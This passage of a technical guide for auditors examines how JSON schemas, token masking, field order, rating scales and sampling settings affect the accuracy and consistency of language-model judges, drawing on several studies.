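Truncation caused most of Haiku's collapse in accuracy. Almost half of its JSON replies hit the 2,048-token limit, and it scored 84.0 per cent when the limit was raised to 8,192. GPT-4o mini never hit the limit and gained almost nothing from a higher one. Fan concludes that formatting and reasoning compete for the same capacity. That is plausible, but the scores would be much the same if filling in a long form simply led the model to work through the problem badly.

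With a short form of one reasoning field and one answer field, Haiku scored 90.3 per cent and GPT-4o mini 58.3 per cent, about the same as they did in free text in the same batch. The claim-checking schema is much closer to this short form than to the long form.

Stronger models may lose some accuracy too. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2 to 91.0 per cent on 133 competition problems, but only ten answers went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right, so chance could explain the drop. When Fan repeated the long-form test on Sonnet, which had scored 93 per cent in the original batch, it scored 60 and 63 per cent. Fan blames a change on the provider's servers. If that's right, a judge's accuracy could drop 30 points between two runs even if the auditor changed nothing.

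Fan tested prompts, JSON mode and tool calls, but not strict decoding. The results therefore bear on whether asking for a format reduces accuracy, not on whether masking tokens does.

### Matched prompts

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues compared masked and unmasked output from ten open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters, keeping the prompt and expected format the same. They distinguished a format mask, which enforces only the fields and lets the answer be any text, from a validity mask, which also enforces a known property of the answer, such as having exactly four letters.

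In 40 comparisons on the last-letter task and a harder version with eight names, the format mask never lowered a model's average score, and often didn't change it. The validity mask helped more, raising accuracy by 17.4 points in one case. A judge's `enum` list is a validity mask, since it rules out every verdict that isn't in the standard.

Some of the gains in the study are very large because it used a strict parser, which rejected even a correct object inside a code fence. Gemma 2 9B scored 0 per cent on GSM8K when prompted for JSON and 86.7 per cent when the decoder enforced it. Nearly all of its unmasked replies had failed the parser. The gain would probably be far smaller if a script stripped the fences first. Lee and colleagues accepted right answers in any format, whereas Nguyen and colleagues counted every broken format as wrong. That difference largely explains why one study found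 a small loss of accuracy from masking and the other found none.

### The proof and its assumptions

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that masking can't lower accuracy under certain conditions. They hold fixed the prompt and any reasoning the model has already written, so accuracy is the probability that the model now writes the correct answer. The formula for strict decoding given earlier implies that masking can't lower this probability, and that it raises it if the mask removes any token the model might otherwise have written at some step of that answer.

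The algebra is right, but it relies on three assumptions:

- **The reasoning is the same in both runs.** A model that would have worked through the problem before opening the JSON object can't do so if the mask demands a brace first. When the mask affects the reasoning as well as the answer, Nguyen and colleagues accept that accuracy could move either way.
- **The schema permits the correct answer.** A verdict list without *unclear* fails this whenever *unclear* is the right verdict.
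- **Every reply outside the schema counts as wrong.** The proof compares the probability of one exact correct string with and without the mask.

That last assumption is a problem because people often accept several strings as the same answer. Suppose the right verdict is *unsupported*, and an unmasked judge would write "not supported" with probability 0.60, "supported" with 0.25, "unclear" with 0.10 and "unsupported" with 0.05. The schema allows only the last three. The mask removes "not supported" and scales up the rest, so *unsupported* rises from 0.05 to 0.125, and *supported* becomes the most likely verdict at 0.625.

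| How the script scores | Accuracy without the mask | Accuracy with the mask |
|---|---|---|
| "not supported" counts as *unsupported* | 65% | 12.5% |
| Exact labels only | 5% | 12.5% |

The proof covers only the case in the bottom row. The top row applies to an auditor whose old script accepted synonyms, and that auditor would see the judge's accuracy drop sharply.

Nguyen and colleagues tested something close to this. They prompted four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative". A mask that allowed only those two words left accuracy almost unchanged. When the mask instead allowed only substitutes such as "Favorable" and "Critical", accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points. The researchers present this as good news for content filtering, since the models mostly kept the right meaning. For a judge, it is a reason to use exactly the same labels in the prompt and the `enum` list. A team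 that renames a verdict in only one of them can lose accuracy without getting an error message.

### How much can a mask change?

The same formula also limits how much masking can change accuracy, because masking moves only the probability that the model would have put on forbidden replies. If 2 per cent of a judge's unmasked replies would break the grammar, masking can raise or lower its accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. At temperature 0, masking doesn't change a reply that already fits the grammar.

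Some current judges almost never break the format. Adding a mask to the GPT-5.4 judge that Berriche and colleagues used could have changed about one verdict in 10,000, if the grammar accepted the same text as the validator. For such a judge, it is more important to test how asking for JSON affects accuracy than to test how the mask does.

On Anthropic's API, nobody can test the mask entirely on its own, because switching on structured outputs changes the prompt too.

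### The calendar result again

In Ray's calendar runs, all 200 unmasked replies were valid, which suggests that the true share of invalid replies was below about 1.5 per cent. If masking was the only difference between the two runs, the ceiling implies that accuracy could have moved by only a point or two. It fell by 43.5 points, so something else very likely changed as well.

The prompt is one possible cause. Ray's printed template includes the meeting details and an instruction to return JSON, but not the field names. A model of this size would be very unlikely to guess `start_time` and `duration_minutes` correctly 200 times in a row, so the unmasked run presumably had further instructions. It isn't clear whether the masked run had them too.

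Field order and whitespace could also matter. A decoding engine may require the schema's field order and its own spacing, so it can forbid a reply that a validator, which accepts any order and spacing, would pass. The share of forbidden replies could then be large even if every reply was valid, and the ceiling of 1.5 points wouldn't apply. Ray's schema puts the title first and the duration fourth, but the request begins with the duration.

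Ray doesn't report the temperature. On the short-answer test, a second software engine gave similar results for the two Qwen models but a different score for SmolLM2. That check didn't include the calendar task.

All 104 wrong entries in the masked run had the wrong duration, and in 102 of them that was the only error. In one case, a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute one. If masking had weakened the model's reasoning in general, we would expect more errors in dates, times and names as well. The pattern looks more like a fault in how the duration field was set up, though only a rerun with matched prompts and logged tokens could confirm it.

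The result still shows that a working system can go from 8.5 to 52 per cent wrong entries while its validity stays at 100 per cent, but it isn't good evidence that the mask caused the increase.

### Hermes-4-405B

A much larger model produced a similarly puzzling result. Matveev (2026), in *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON*, had 21 models write small data records, such as a customer order, from a description. Hermes-4-405B got 92.5 per cent right at the first attempt with a plain prompt, but 35.0 per cent with the API's JSON setting. After it received error messages, its accuracy rose to 100 per cent with the JSON setting and stayed at 92.5 per cent with the plain prompt.

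Matveev reads this as a strict grammar hindering a strong model, but there are reasons to doubt that. The benchmark has only four test cases, and running each one ten times at temperature 0 mostly repeats the same answer. The test used JSON mode, which doesn't enforce a schema. Most of the other models' scores, including those of several large models, changed by five points or less, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 0 to 75 per cent.

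Hermes-4-70B fell too, from 75.0 to 37.5 per cent, which suggests a trait shared by the Hermes family. Perhaps these models tend to open with text that JSON mode forbids. The mask still allowed the correct records, because the model produced all of them under the same setting after feedback. This suggests that auditors should test the exact model with the exact setting, since a model's size doesn't predict how the setting will affect it.

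### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

The remedies that researchers have tested mostly share one idea, which is to let the model finish thinking before the format applies.

In the simplest version, the model answers in free prose and a second call turns the answer into fields. For the open models in Lee and colleagues' study, this did significantly better than a single formatted reply in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly worse in two, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Using two calls roughly doubles the number of tokens. Enforcing the format is useful in the second call. On the last-letter task, Nguyen and colleagues gained about 3 to 6 points by masking tokens during extraction, partly because they also told the decoder how long the answer had to be.

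The same can happen in one call. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) let a model write freely until it produces a trigger token, and only then switch on the mask. In the October comparison, this method scored higher on GSM8K than reasoning inside the JSON object for eight of nine models and tied with it for the ninth, using fewer than 15 extra tokens. The method requires control over the decoder, so it suits auditors who run open models themselves.

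A prompt can ask the model to think first and write the JSON at the end, but not under strict decoding from the first token, which forces the reply to begin with a brace. Fan found that thinking first raised Haiku's accuracy with the long form from 54 to 82 per cent, compared with 89 per cent in free text.

For most auditors, the easiest option is to turn on the reasoning phase that many current models have before the reply. Current APIs leave that phase unconstrained and apply the schema only to the visible answer. When Lee and colleagues turned it on, formatted replies improved significantly in 43 of 72 comparisons and got significantly worse in 11. Part of that improvement comes from more reasoning, but formatted replies also came close to free replies that had the same reasoning phase. Formatted replies averaged between 3 points worse and 8 points better, depending on the model and task.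 The format rarely came up in the reasoning. In Fan's test of Opus 4.7, the reasoning phase raised the JSON score from 91.0 to 94.7 per cent.

This also avoids a problem Anthropic warns about, that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal. The model can work through the problem at length in the reasoning phase and put only a short explanation in the JSON object.

In *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation*, Deng, Kung and Peng (2025) tested DECO-G, a method that gives the model only the task, without format instructions. A separate module estimates how likely each possible next token is to lead to a reply in the required format, and adjusts the probabilities accordingly. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.8 per cent with JSON requested, 75.7 with JSON enforced by Outlines and 85.2 with DECO-G. It scored 82.3 with an unenforced plain-language answer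 template, so most of the improvement over JSON required no special method.

### What researchers have tested on judges

Tam and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues, Kurt, Ray, Fan and Matveev did not test judges. Lee and colleagues used judges to score answers but didn't vary the judges' own output format. Biskupski and Kleber tested judges but settled on one JSON format before measuring accuracy.

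Deng and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on maths and on judging summaries, with the format either requested or enforced by Outlines. They report that DECO-G did better than both approaches on judging as well as maths, so how a system handles the format seems to matter for judges of this size. That finding alone doesn't establish whether an ordinary mask is better than a plain request, and the models are much weaker than the judges an auditor would choose today.

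*AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for judges that assess tool calls, compared a free-form prompt with a JSON prompt that took the metrics one by one. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the JSON prompt scored 4.8 to 6.5 points higher. With QwQ-32B, it scored 3.9 points higher on easy items and 2.4 higher on medium ones, but 0.8 lower on hard ones. Going through the metrics separately may have helped as much as the JSON did. Turning QwQ-32B's reasoning on or off changed its scores by no more than 0.2 points, far less than the gains that reasoning brings in maths.

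*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) enforced a schema on a judge, and parse failures fell from about 24 per cent to almost none. The study was designed to measure how much verdicts vary, not how often they are right. The parse failures were also partly due to the study's own setup, which limited that judge to only 128 tokens of reasoning.

How far the results from maths and tool calls carry over depends on what the judge has to do. Checking whether a short passage supports a claim is mostly choosing a label, so the classification results are the better guide. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) similarly summarises earlier work as showing that format constraints tend to hurt open-ended reasoning but leave classification unaffected or improve it. The film-review experiment fits that pattern. Checking a long proof, or working out from a 200-step transcript whether an agent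 broke a rule, is closer to competition maths, so an auditor should expect lower accuracy unless the judge can reason first.

An auditor can test whether the format makes a particular judge less accurate by running the three versions on items with known answers and comparing the verdicts. Suppose that out of 300 items, the judge gets 12 wrong in strict JSON that it got right in free prose, and 5 right that it got wrong in free prose. That is a net loss of 2.3 points, but a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in seven if the format made no difference. A test of this size will detect a collapse like Haiku's but won't reliably detect a loss of two or three points.

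Losses that small can still matter when violations are rare. If a new format raised the false-flag rate in the earlier 1,000-claim example from 5 to 8 per cent and changed nothing else, overall accuracy would fall from 94.8 to 91.9 per cent, but the share of flags that are correct would fall from 43 to 32 per cent. The auditor should therefore compare the error rates for each label, because a format that makes the judge slightly more likely to label claims *unsupported* will barely change its overall accuracy.

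## How do the order, type and number of fields affect the judgement?

A judge writes its fields in order, so an explanation can change the verdict only if it comes before the verdict. In the nurses example, a judge that has just written "the passage gives a share below half" is unlikely to continue with *supported*. If it writes *supported* first, it is more likely to interpret the 46 per cent in a way that fits that verdict.

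Asking for a field can affect the verdict even if the judge fills it in after the verdict, because the judge reads the whole request before it writes anything. Xinran Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partially or not at all. The verdict always came first, but the instructions and the later fields varied. On questions whose full answer has several parts, GPT-4.1 recognized 16 per cent of the incomplete answers when it had to list the candidate's claims, and 87 per cent when it had to list the reference's claims and note which were missing from the candidate.

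Most of that difference probably comes from the instructions, but the fields may matter too. In another test, Zhang told the judge to assess the answer as a whole and changed only the fields after the verdict, from general notes to lists of claims. Claude Opus 4.6 got 44 out of 50 right with general notes and 40 with lists of claims, while GPT-4.1 got 36 and 31. The samples are small, and nothing enforced the format. Many replies in the study had text around the JSON, so some judges may have worked through the claims before giving a verdict.

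### Providers that rearrange the fields

The output fields don't always follow the order in the schema file. Anthropic puts optional fields last, but the auditor can avoid this by marking every field as required.

Google's API used to sort fields alphabetically. Castillo (2024) discovered this in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, after Gemini 1.5 Flash lost more than ten points on reasoning tasks when he gave it a schema. The schema listed `reasoning` and then `answer`, but the model wrote the answer first. He then tried 100 randomly generated schemas, and every output was in alphabetical order. Renaming `answer` to `solution` put the reasoning first and removed most of the loss.

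With the new field name and better prompts, the model scored 93.0 per cent on GSM8K with an enforced schema, compared with 47.8 in Tam and colleagues' original test. Better prompts can explain only a little of that gain, since the free-text score rose by four points, from 89.3 to 93.7. Order wasn't the only problem, because on the swapped-objects task the model still scored 86.2 per cent with the enforced schema, compared with 97.2 in free text.

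Alphabetical sorting would have put `confidence` first in the claim-checking schema, so the judge would have given a confidence value before looking for any evidence. It would also have moved the verdict, `correct`, ahead of the reasoning in the medical judge's schema. Google announced in *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) that the API now keeps the schema's order for Gemini 2.5 and later models.

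A standard validator won't notice a changed order, but Python keeps the fields in the order they arrive, so one line is enough to check:

```python
assert list(json.loads(reply.text)) == list(schema["properties"])
```

### Explanation first or verdict first?

The best recent test of field order in language-model judges mostly favours putting the verdict before the explanation. The usual advice, which judges commonly follow, is to ask for the explanation first. That order makes sense for a maths problem, where a model that answers immediately has skipped the working.

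*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reports that test. The judges were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and GPT-OSS-20B, a larger one from OpenAI. They assessed two small models' answers to open-ended medical and scientific questions, checking one criterion per call, such as whether an answer mentions a particular side effect. Combining the two judges, two answering models and two subjects gave eight settings.

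To get gold labels, meaning the labels treated as correct, the researchers took the majority vote of three stronger models: GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. They then compared three formats:

- **Explanation first.** The judge explains whether the answer meets the criterion, then writes true or false.
- **Verdict first.** The judge writes the same two fields in the opposite order.
- **Verdict only.** The judge leaves the explanation empty.

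Asking for the verdict before the explanation gave the highest accuracy in five of the eight settings. In seven settings, the explanations also supported the verdicts more often than when the explanation came first, according to GPT-OSS-120B, which checked each pair. The verdict-first format was also the most robust in seven settings to an added instruction to apply the criterion more strictly or more leniently. Asking for only a verdict gave the most repeatable verdicts.

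When the judges' verdicts were used to train the answering models, putting the verdict first produced the best model in 12 of 16 comparisons. The advantage was clearest with the smaller judge.

The accuracy result is weaker than it sounds. If the three formats were equally good and the settings independent, a given format would come first in at least five of the eight settings by chance about one time in eleven. The gold labels also came from other models, one of which belongs to the same family as a judge. The prompt set the field order, without strict decoding to enforce it.

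The consistency result is weak evidence of accuracy, because a judge that writes its explanation after the verdict can fit the explanation to the verdict. It can wrongly answer *supported* and then give an explanation fully consistent with that answer. An auditor who reads only the explanations may find such a judge more convincing even if it is no more accurate.

The judges were also more lenient when they gave the verdict before the explanation. They correctly identified more of the criteria that answers met, but fewer of the criteria that answers failed. That is a disadvantage in an audit that looks for failures. Suppose the judge in the earlier 1,000-claim example caught 80 per cent of the unsupported claims instead of 90, and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the rest instead of 5. Its overall accuracy would rise from 94.8 to 96.3 per cent, but it would miss eight unsupported claims instead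 of four.

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports that its judge, OLMo2-32B-IT, agreed better with human annotators when it gave the score first. The judge rated text from 0 to 2, using prompts from an earlier study that had asked for an explanation before the score. Because the researchers needed only the scores, putting them first also let them cut each judgement from about 150 tokens to 10.

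### Why explaining first can hurt

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weaker judge writes a bad explanation and then follows it. Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a judge that gives its verdict immediately gets the nurses claim right 75 per cent of the time. If it explains first, it gets the claim right 98 per cent of the time after a sound explanation but only 10 per cent after a faulty one. With q for the share of explanations that are sound:

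```
accuracy with explanation first = 0.98 × q + 0.10 × (1 − q)
```

Explaining before answering helps a judge only if its explanations are sound more than about 74 per cent of the time. A judge whose explanations are sound 90 per cent of the time reaches 89 per cent accuracy, but at 60 per cent it reaches only 63 per cent and would do better to answer immediately.

This could explain why the usual advice works for some tasks and not others. An immediate answer to a long calculation is close to a guess, so even imperfect working helps. When the task is to judge a single criterion, the immediate answer may already be good, and a bad sentence in a weak judge's explanation can do more harm. This is only a possibility, because none of these studies measured how often the explanations were sound.

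### Judges that reason before the object

A judge that reasons before producing the JSON object may have reached a verdict before it writes the first field. Any explanation in the object then comes after the decision, even if the schema puts it before the verdict field, so field order should matter less.

The order studies above don't test that guess, though it is reasonable. OLMo2-32B-IT has no separate reasoning phase, and Zhang and colleagues report switching reasoning off only for a different set of experiments. *Cherry-pick Override* found that making GPT-5.6 Terra list the evidence first changed its verdicts, some for the better and some for the worse, which suggests that what precedes the verdict can still matter for a recent model.

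More reasoning doesn't always change a judge's accuracy much. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, judges on a classification task were right 96.5 per cent of the time at the default reasoning effort and 96.4 per cent at low effort. Field order can make little difference to accuracy on a task that easy.

A judge's long working belongs in the reasoning phase, because an output field that asks for it can trigger a refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* calls this refusal category `reasoning_extraction`. The category also covers requests for private notes or a running log, even if they appear in a system prompt or a tool description.

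The auditor can still ask for a short explanation or the evidence behind a result. After such a refusal, Anthropic recommends changing the prompt instead of retrying, and it charges for the refused request even if the model has written nothing. The auditor can also request a summary of the judge's reasoning phase, which arrives outside the JSON object.

### True or false, labels and scores

A true-or-false field is the simplest verdict, but its meaning depends on how the auditor words the criterion. Some criteria in Zhang and colleagues' study describe faults, such as "fails to give the user accurate information". For these, `true` means the answer is bad. Their prompt needs two worked examples to explain this to the judge. Named labels such as *supported* are harder to misread, both for the judge and for whoever analyses the results.

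Numeric scores can record degrees, but they aren't necessarily more accurate than true-or-false verdicts. When Zhang and colleagues replaced true or false with a rating from 0 to 10, accuracy rose in three of four settings for the small judge and fell in all four for GPT-OSS-20B. Explanations matched the true-or-false verdicts more closely than they matched the ratings in seven of the eight settings. The ratings were more stable than the verdicts in seven of eight, both when the judge repeated the task and when the instructions became stricter or more lenient.

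Much of that stability may come from how the researchers measured it. Two ratings that differ by one point count as 90 per cent agreement, while a switch from true to false counts as zero. If the pass mark is 5, an item rated 4 on one run and 6 on the next fails and then passes, yet the two ratings count as 80 per cent agreement. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the scale, because the rating prompt puts the score first and the true-or-false prompt puts the explanation first.

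The choice of scale affects scores too. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate the same answers on 13 scales and converted the scores to a range of 0 to 100. Of these scores, 14.2 per cent differed by more than 10 points from those given on a scale of 0 to 5, and 5.7 per cent differed by more than 20. Scores differed more often on tasks that call for judgement, such as assessing writing, than on tasks with a checkable answer.

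Odd scales caused the worst problems because judges tend to use familiar numbers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the most common score was 7.0, which GPT-5-mini gave 58.5 per cent of the time. On the scale from 0 to 5, it gave the maximum 78.9 per cent of the time. After conversion, the two favourite scores look quite different:

```
converted score = 100 × (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

7.0 on 6.2–7.2:  100 × 0.8 / 1.0 = 80
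5   on 0–5:      100 × 5 / 5     = 100
```

Results also differ between scales that auditors are more likely to use than 6.2 to 7.2. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the average was 97.4 with a scale from 0 to 5 and 93.3 with scales from 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. An auditor who changed scales between two audits could mistake that difference for a decline in quality. Some of the differences in individual scores are presumably ordinary variation between runs.

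Stronger judges were generally less sensitive to the scale. When Kim and colleagues compared a scale from 0 to 5 with an awkward one from 0.74 to 1.48, 12.7 per cent of GPT-5.4's scores moved by more than 10 points, against 99.1 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. Telling GPT-5-mini to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent answer helped. On maths problems scored from 6.2 to 7.2, this cut the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points from 64.8 to 3.2 per cent, but on Arena-Hard the share fell only from 97.1 to 71.6 per cent. Listing the permitted scores helped less, so putting every value in an `enum` probably won't fix the problem.

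### Round numbers and pass marks

A judge that scores from 0 to 100 may use only a few of the 101 possible values. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied models that give harmful answers on many topics after training on a narrow set of bad examples. The judge, a version of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, ran with strict decoding at temperature 0. It gave each answer two whole-number scores, one for coherence and one for alignment, where a low alignment score means that the answer endorses harm.

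Across 2,100 answers from one group of models, the judge used only ten different alignment scores, all multiples of five. More than four fifths of the answers scored either 20 or 30. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 and was coherent, so the result depended heavily on whether the judge wrote 20 or 30.

The reported rate for this group was 27.7 per cent. If a score of exactly 30 had also counted as misaligned, the rate would have exceeded 80 per cent, since every answer in the group passed the coherence test. Nadaf recognized the problem and compared average scores instead of relying on the pass mark.

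The schema allowed any whole number, so it didn't cause the rounding. An auditor who needs a yes-or-no result should ask for a label and define it in words, which avoids having to choose a pass mark after the scoring. If a score is necessary, a histogram will show whether the judge uses the whole range.

Strict decoding did prevent a worse error. Some projects calculate a score from the model's probabilities instead of reading the written number. They multiply each possible score by its probability and add up the results, which gives a smoother scale. This method usually looks only at the first token, but Nadaf's judge wrote numbers one digit at a time, so a coherence score of 85 would have been read as 8. Every answer would then have fallen below the minimum coherence score of 50, and the reported misalignment rate would have been zero, without any error message. Reading a complete integer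 field from a valid object avoids this.

### One call or many?

An auditor with five criteria can request all five verdicts in one JSON object or make five separate calls. A single object is cheaper because the judge reads the material only once. But the judge then writes each verdict after the verdicts and explanations for the earlier criteria, so field order can affect every verdict after the first.

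Zhang and colleagues compared one call per criterion with one call for the full list. Judging the full list in one call was less accurate in seven of eight settings. With the small judge, it also raised the share of criteria marked as met, especially in roughly the first two thirds of the list. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

Checking criteria together rather than separately could have a large effect on total scores. In one setting on scientific questions, the small judge gave both answers the same total in 26.3 per cent of pairs when it checked criteria separately, and in 63.6 per cent when it checked them together. For GPT-OSS-20B, ties rose only from 28.9 to 35.9 per cent.

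Even with a stronger model, one question can still influence the answer to another. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), judges read explanations of why a system had denied a request and rated whether the stated reasons were true, whether changing the facts named would get the request allowed, and how good the explanation was overall. The paper measures these ratings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

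GPT-6 Luna's rating of whether the change would work scored 0.96 when it answered all three questions together and 0.97 when it answered that question alone. Its quality rating scored 0.94 together but 0.89 alone. The earlier question apparently led the judge to consider whether the change would work when rating quality, which made the quality rating more accurate. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat the two ratings as independent evidence.

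The wording of the question mattered more than how the calls were split. When asked whether the reasons were true, three judges passed nearly everything, and their ratings scored only 0.54 to 0.56. Asking about a specific outcome worked far better for GPT-6 Luna and Gemma-4-31B, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 0.67.

Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, also found that separate calls worked better. They had GPT-4.1 mini check data that other models had extracted from documents, and one call per field was consistently better at finding wrong values than a single call that scored every field. When the judge gave only one score for the whole document, it overlooked mistakes in some fields. Requiring a score for each field made it consider them all.

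With one call per field, a form with 50 fields needs 50 calls. Goh and Mueller propose a compromise that always uses five calls, some to score the whole document and some to score every field. They report that it also beats one call per field. They work at Cleanlab, the company that makes the method, so an independent test would be valuable.

More fields also mean more chances for an error. On a task with 56 fields of personal information, GPT-5 got 97.9 per cent of the fields right but only 46 per cent of the documents completely right. Averaging trust scores across fields can hide errors in individual fields. In one of Goh and Mueller's examples, an invoice has four fields with trust scores of 0.99, 0.03, 0.16 and 0.98. The ordinary average is 0.54, a middling score even though two of the fields are almost certainly wrong. Their method uses a harmonic mean, which gives low scores more weight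 and here gives about 0.10.

For most audits, it makes sense to start with one criterion per call and combine criteria only if a test on labelled items shows that the verdicts remain accurate. Auditors who combine them should vary the order of the criteria between items, so that the same one doesn't always benefit or suffer from its position.

### The claim-checking schema, revised

For a judge with a reasoning phase, the schema could now look like this:

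```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "evidence_quote": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "Words copied from the passage; empty if none bear on the claim"
    },
    "verdict": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["supported", "rejected", "unclear", "missing_passage"]
    },
    "explanation": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "One sentence linking the quote to the verdict"
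    }
  },
  "required": ["evidence_quote", "verdict", "explanation"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The verdict now comes before the explanation. The judge can work through the item in its reasoning phase, and a poorly worded explanation can no longer change the verdict. If a long explanation hits the token limit, the verdict has already been written. The evidence for this order is modest, so the auditor should try both orders on labelled items and compare the errors for each label. A judge without a reasoning phase should probably explain first if the standard takes several steps to apply.

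The quote stays first so that the judge has to look for evidence before it decides. An invented or irrelevant quote could still mislead the judge, but a program can check whether the quote appears in the passage, which it can't do for an argument.

The schema no longer has a `confidence` field because Anthropic's API can't enforce its range, judges favour round numbers, and stated confidence did little to separate right verdicts from wrong ones in the fact-checking study. Leaving it out also removes the temptation to choose a pass mark. An auditor who wants a score for deciding which verdicts to reread can ask for one in a separate call.

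The label *rejected* replaces *unsupported*, with the same definition, so that no two labels begin with the same letters. *Missing_passage* covers failed downloads and cookie notices, which leaves *unclear* for passages that a careful reader could take either way. The prompt has to define all four labels and use exactly the same names as the schema.

**The explanation is limited to one sentence.** It is there to help a human reviewer, not to hold the judge's working.

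The schema has only one verdict, but some claims have several parts. For example, a sentence in a report might read "Most nurses work night shifts, and their pay has fallen." The auditor should split that sentence into two claims and run the judge on each, because a single verdict can't record that the passage supports one claim and contradicts the other.

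## How much do judgements vary under default sampling settings?

The revised schema allows four verdicts, but the judge samples one of them, so a second call on the same item can return a different verdict that also fits the schema. In the studies below, a single verdict matched the judge's majority verdict on the same item 86 to 98 per cent of the time. Auditors used to reduce this variation by setting the temperature to 0, but several leading models no longer support that setting.

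### Temperature and top-p

In the nurses example, the judge gave 0.70 to *unsupported*, 0.20 to *unclear* and 0.10 to *supported*. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 widened the gaps, but every label kept some chance. Top-p, another common sampling setting, cuts off unlikely tokens altogether. The system ranks the tokens from most to least probable, keeps them until their total reaches p, and discards the rest. With a top-p of 0.8, it keeps *unsupported* and *unclear*, because 0.70 alone falls short of 0.8. Rescaling then gives them 0.78 and 0.22, and *supported* can't appear at all. (A related setting, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens.)

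Top-p may be active even if the auditor never set it. Firebase's *model parameters*, a guide for app developers who use Gemini, gives a default of 0.95. If a judge assigns a probability of 0.96 to one verdict and 0.04 to another, that default removes the less likely verdict. An auditor could repeat the call a hundred times, get the same verdict every time, and never learn that the other verdict had a probability of 0.04.

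### Combining the settings with a mask

At any single step, the system can apply the temperature before or after the mask with the same result. Rescaling after the mask divides every allowed probability by the same number, which cancels out. Either way, with p for a token's original probability and T for the temperature, an allowed token ends up with:

```
P(token) = p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over the allowed tokens)
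```

Take the earlier case where the model gave 0.60 to a brace with a quotation mark, 0.10 to a bare brace and 0.30 to "The". A temperature of 0.5 squares these to 0.36, 0.01 and 0.09, and masking "The" then leaves a ratio of 36 to 1, or about 0.97 and 0.03. Masking first gives about 0.86 and 0.14, and squaring those gives the same ratio. The formula needs a temperature above 0. At exactly 0, the mask has to come first, because a system that picked the top token before masking might pick one the schema forbids.

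When top-p is below 1, it matters whether top-p or the schema mask is applied first. Suppose the model starts its output with probabilities of 0.60 for "The", 0.35 for "Here" and 0.05 for the opening brace, and the schema allows only the brace. If top-p is applied first at 0.9, it keeps "The" and "Here", and the mask then removes both, leaving no token to sample. If the mask is applied first, only the brace remains, and its probability becomes 1.

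An empty set of tokens at least causes a visible failure. It is harder to notice when top-p removes only some of the permitted labels. The earlier judge that preferred the forbidden wording "not supported" shows how this happens, again treating each label as one token:

| Label | Free model | Top-p of 0.8, then mask | Mask, then top-p of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| not supported (forbidden) | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
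| supported | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| unclear | 0.10 | 0 | 0.29 |
| unsupported | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

If the engine applies top-p before it masks the tokens that the schema forbids, the judge answers *supported* on every call. Auditors who run an open model can avoid this by checking that their engine masks first, or by setting top-p to 1, which keeps every token.

### What callers can still set

Since Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, Anthropic has returned an error for any request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. The rule also applies to Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Current versions of Anthropic's Python library don't define these settings, so an old audit script may fail before it sends a request.

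OpenAI's reasoning models have similar limits. A developer who requested a temperature of 0.1 from GPT-5 nano got an error stating that the model supports only the default of 1, according to *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's user forum. Another user tested the settings of GPT-5's chat version, which accepted a temperature but not a JSON schema or a request for log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities). Without log-probabilities, an auditor has to estimate the 0.70 in the nurses example by repeating the call, instead of reading it from a single call. Forum posts are weaker evidence than documentation, and these concern the GPT-5 generation, so anyone using a newer model should send a test request.

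In November 2025, Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommended keeping the temperature at its default of 1.0 and warned that lower values could cause looping or worse performance on hard reasoning tasks. Starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, both released in July 2026, Google ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, and it plans to return an error in later generations when a request sets them. Setting a temperature for Gemini 4 therefore either has no effect or makes the request fail.

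For an audit, an ignored setting is worse than a rejected one because the script runs normally and logs a temperature of 0 that was never applied. This can also happen with Claude models when a request goes through an intermediary. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, silently drops the three sampling settings for Claude Opus 4.7, so a request that would fail on Anthropic's own API succeeds through OpenRouter.

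Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter also ignored its `reasoning.effort` setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models. A researcher who used that setting before then to compare a judge at low and high effort may have compared two identical configurations.

One quick way to check whether the temperature setting works is to ask the model for a random number between 1 and 1,000, fifty times, at temperature 0. If the answers vary a lot, the setting isn't working. Identical answers are only weak evidence that it works, because some models often return the same number at higher temperatures too.

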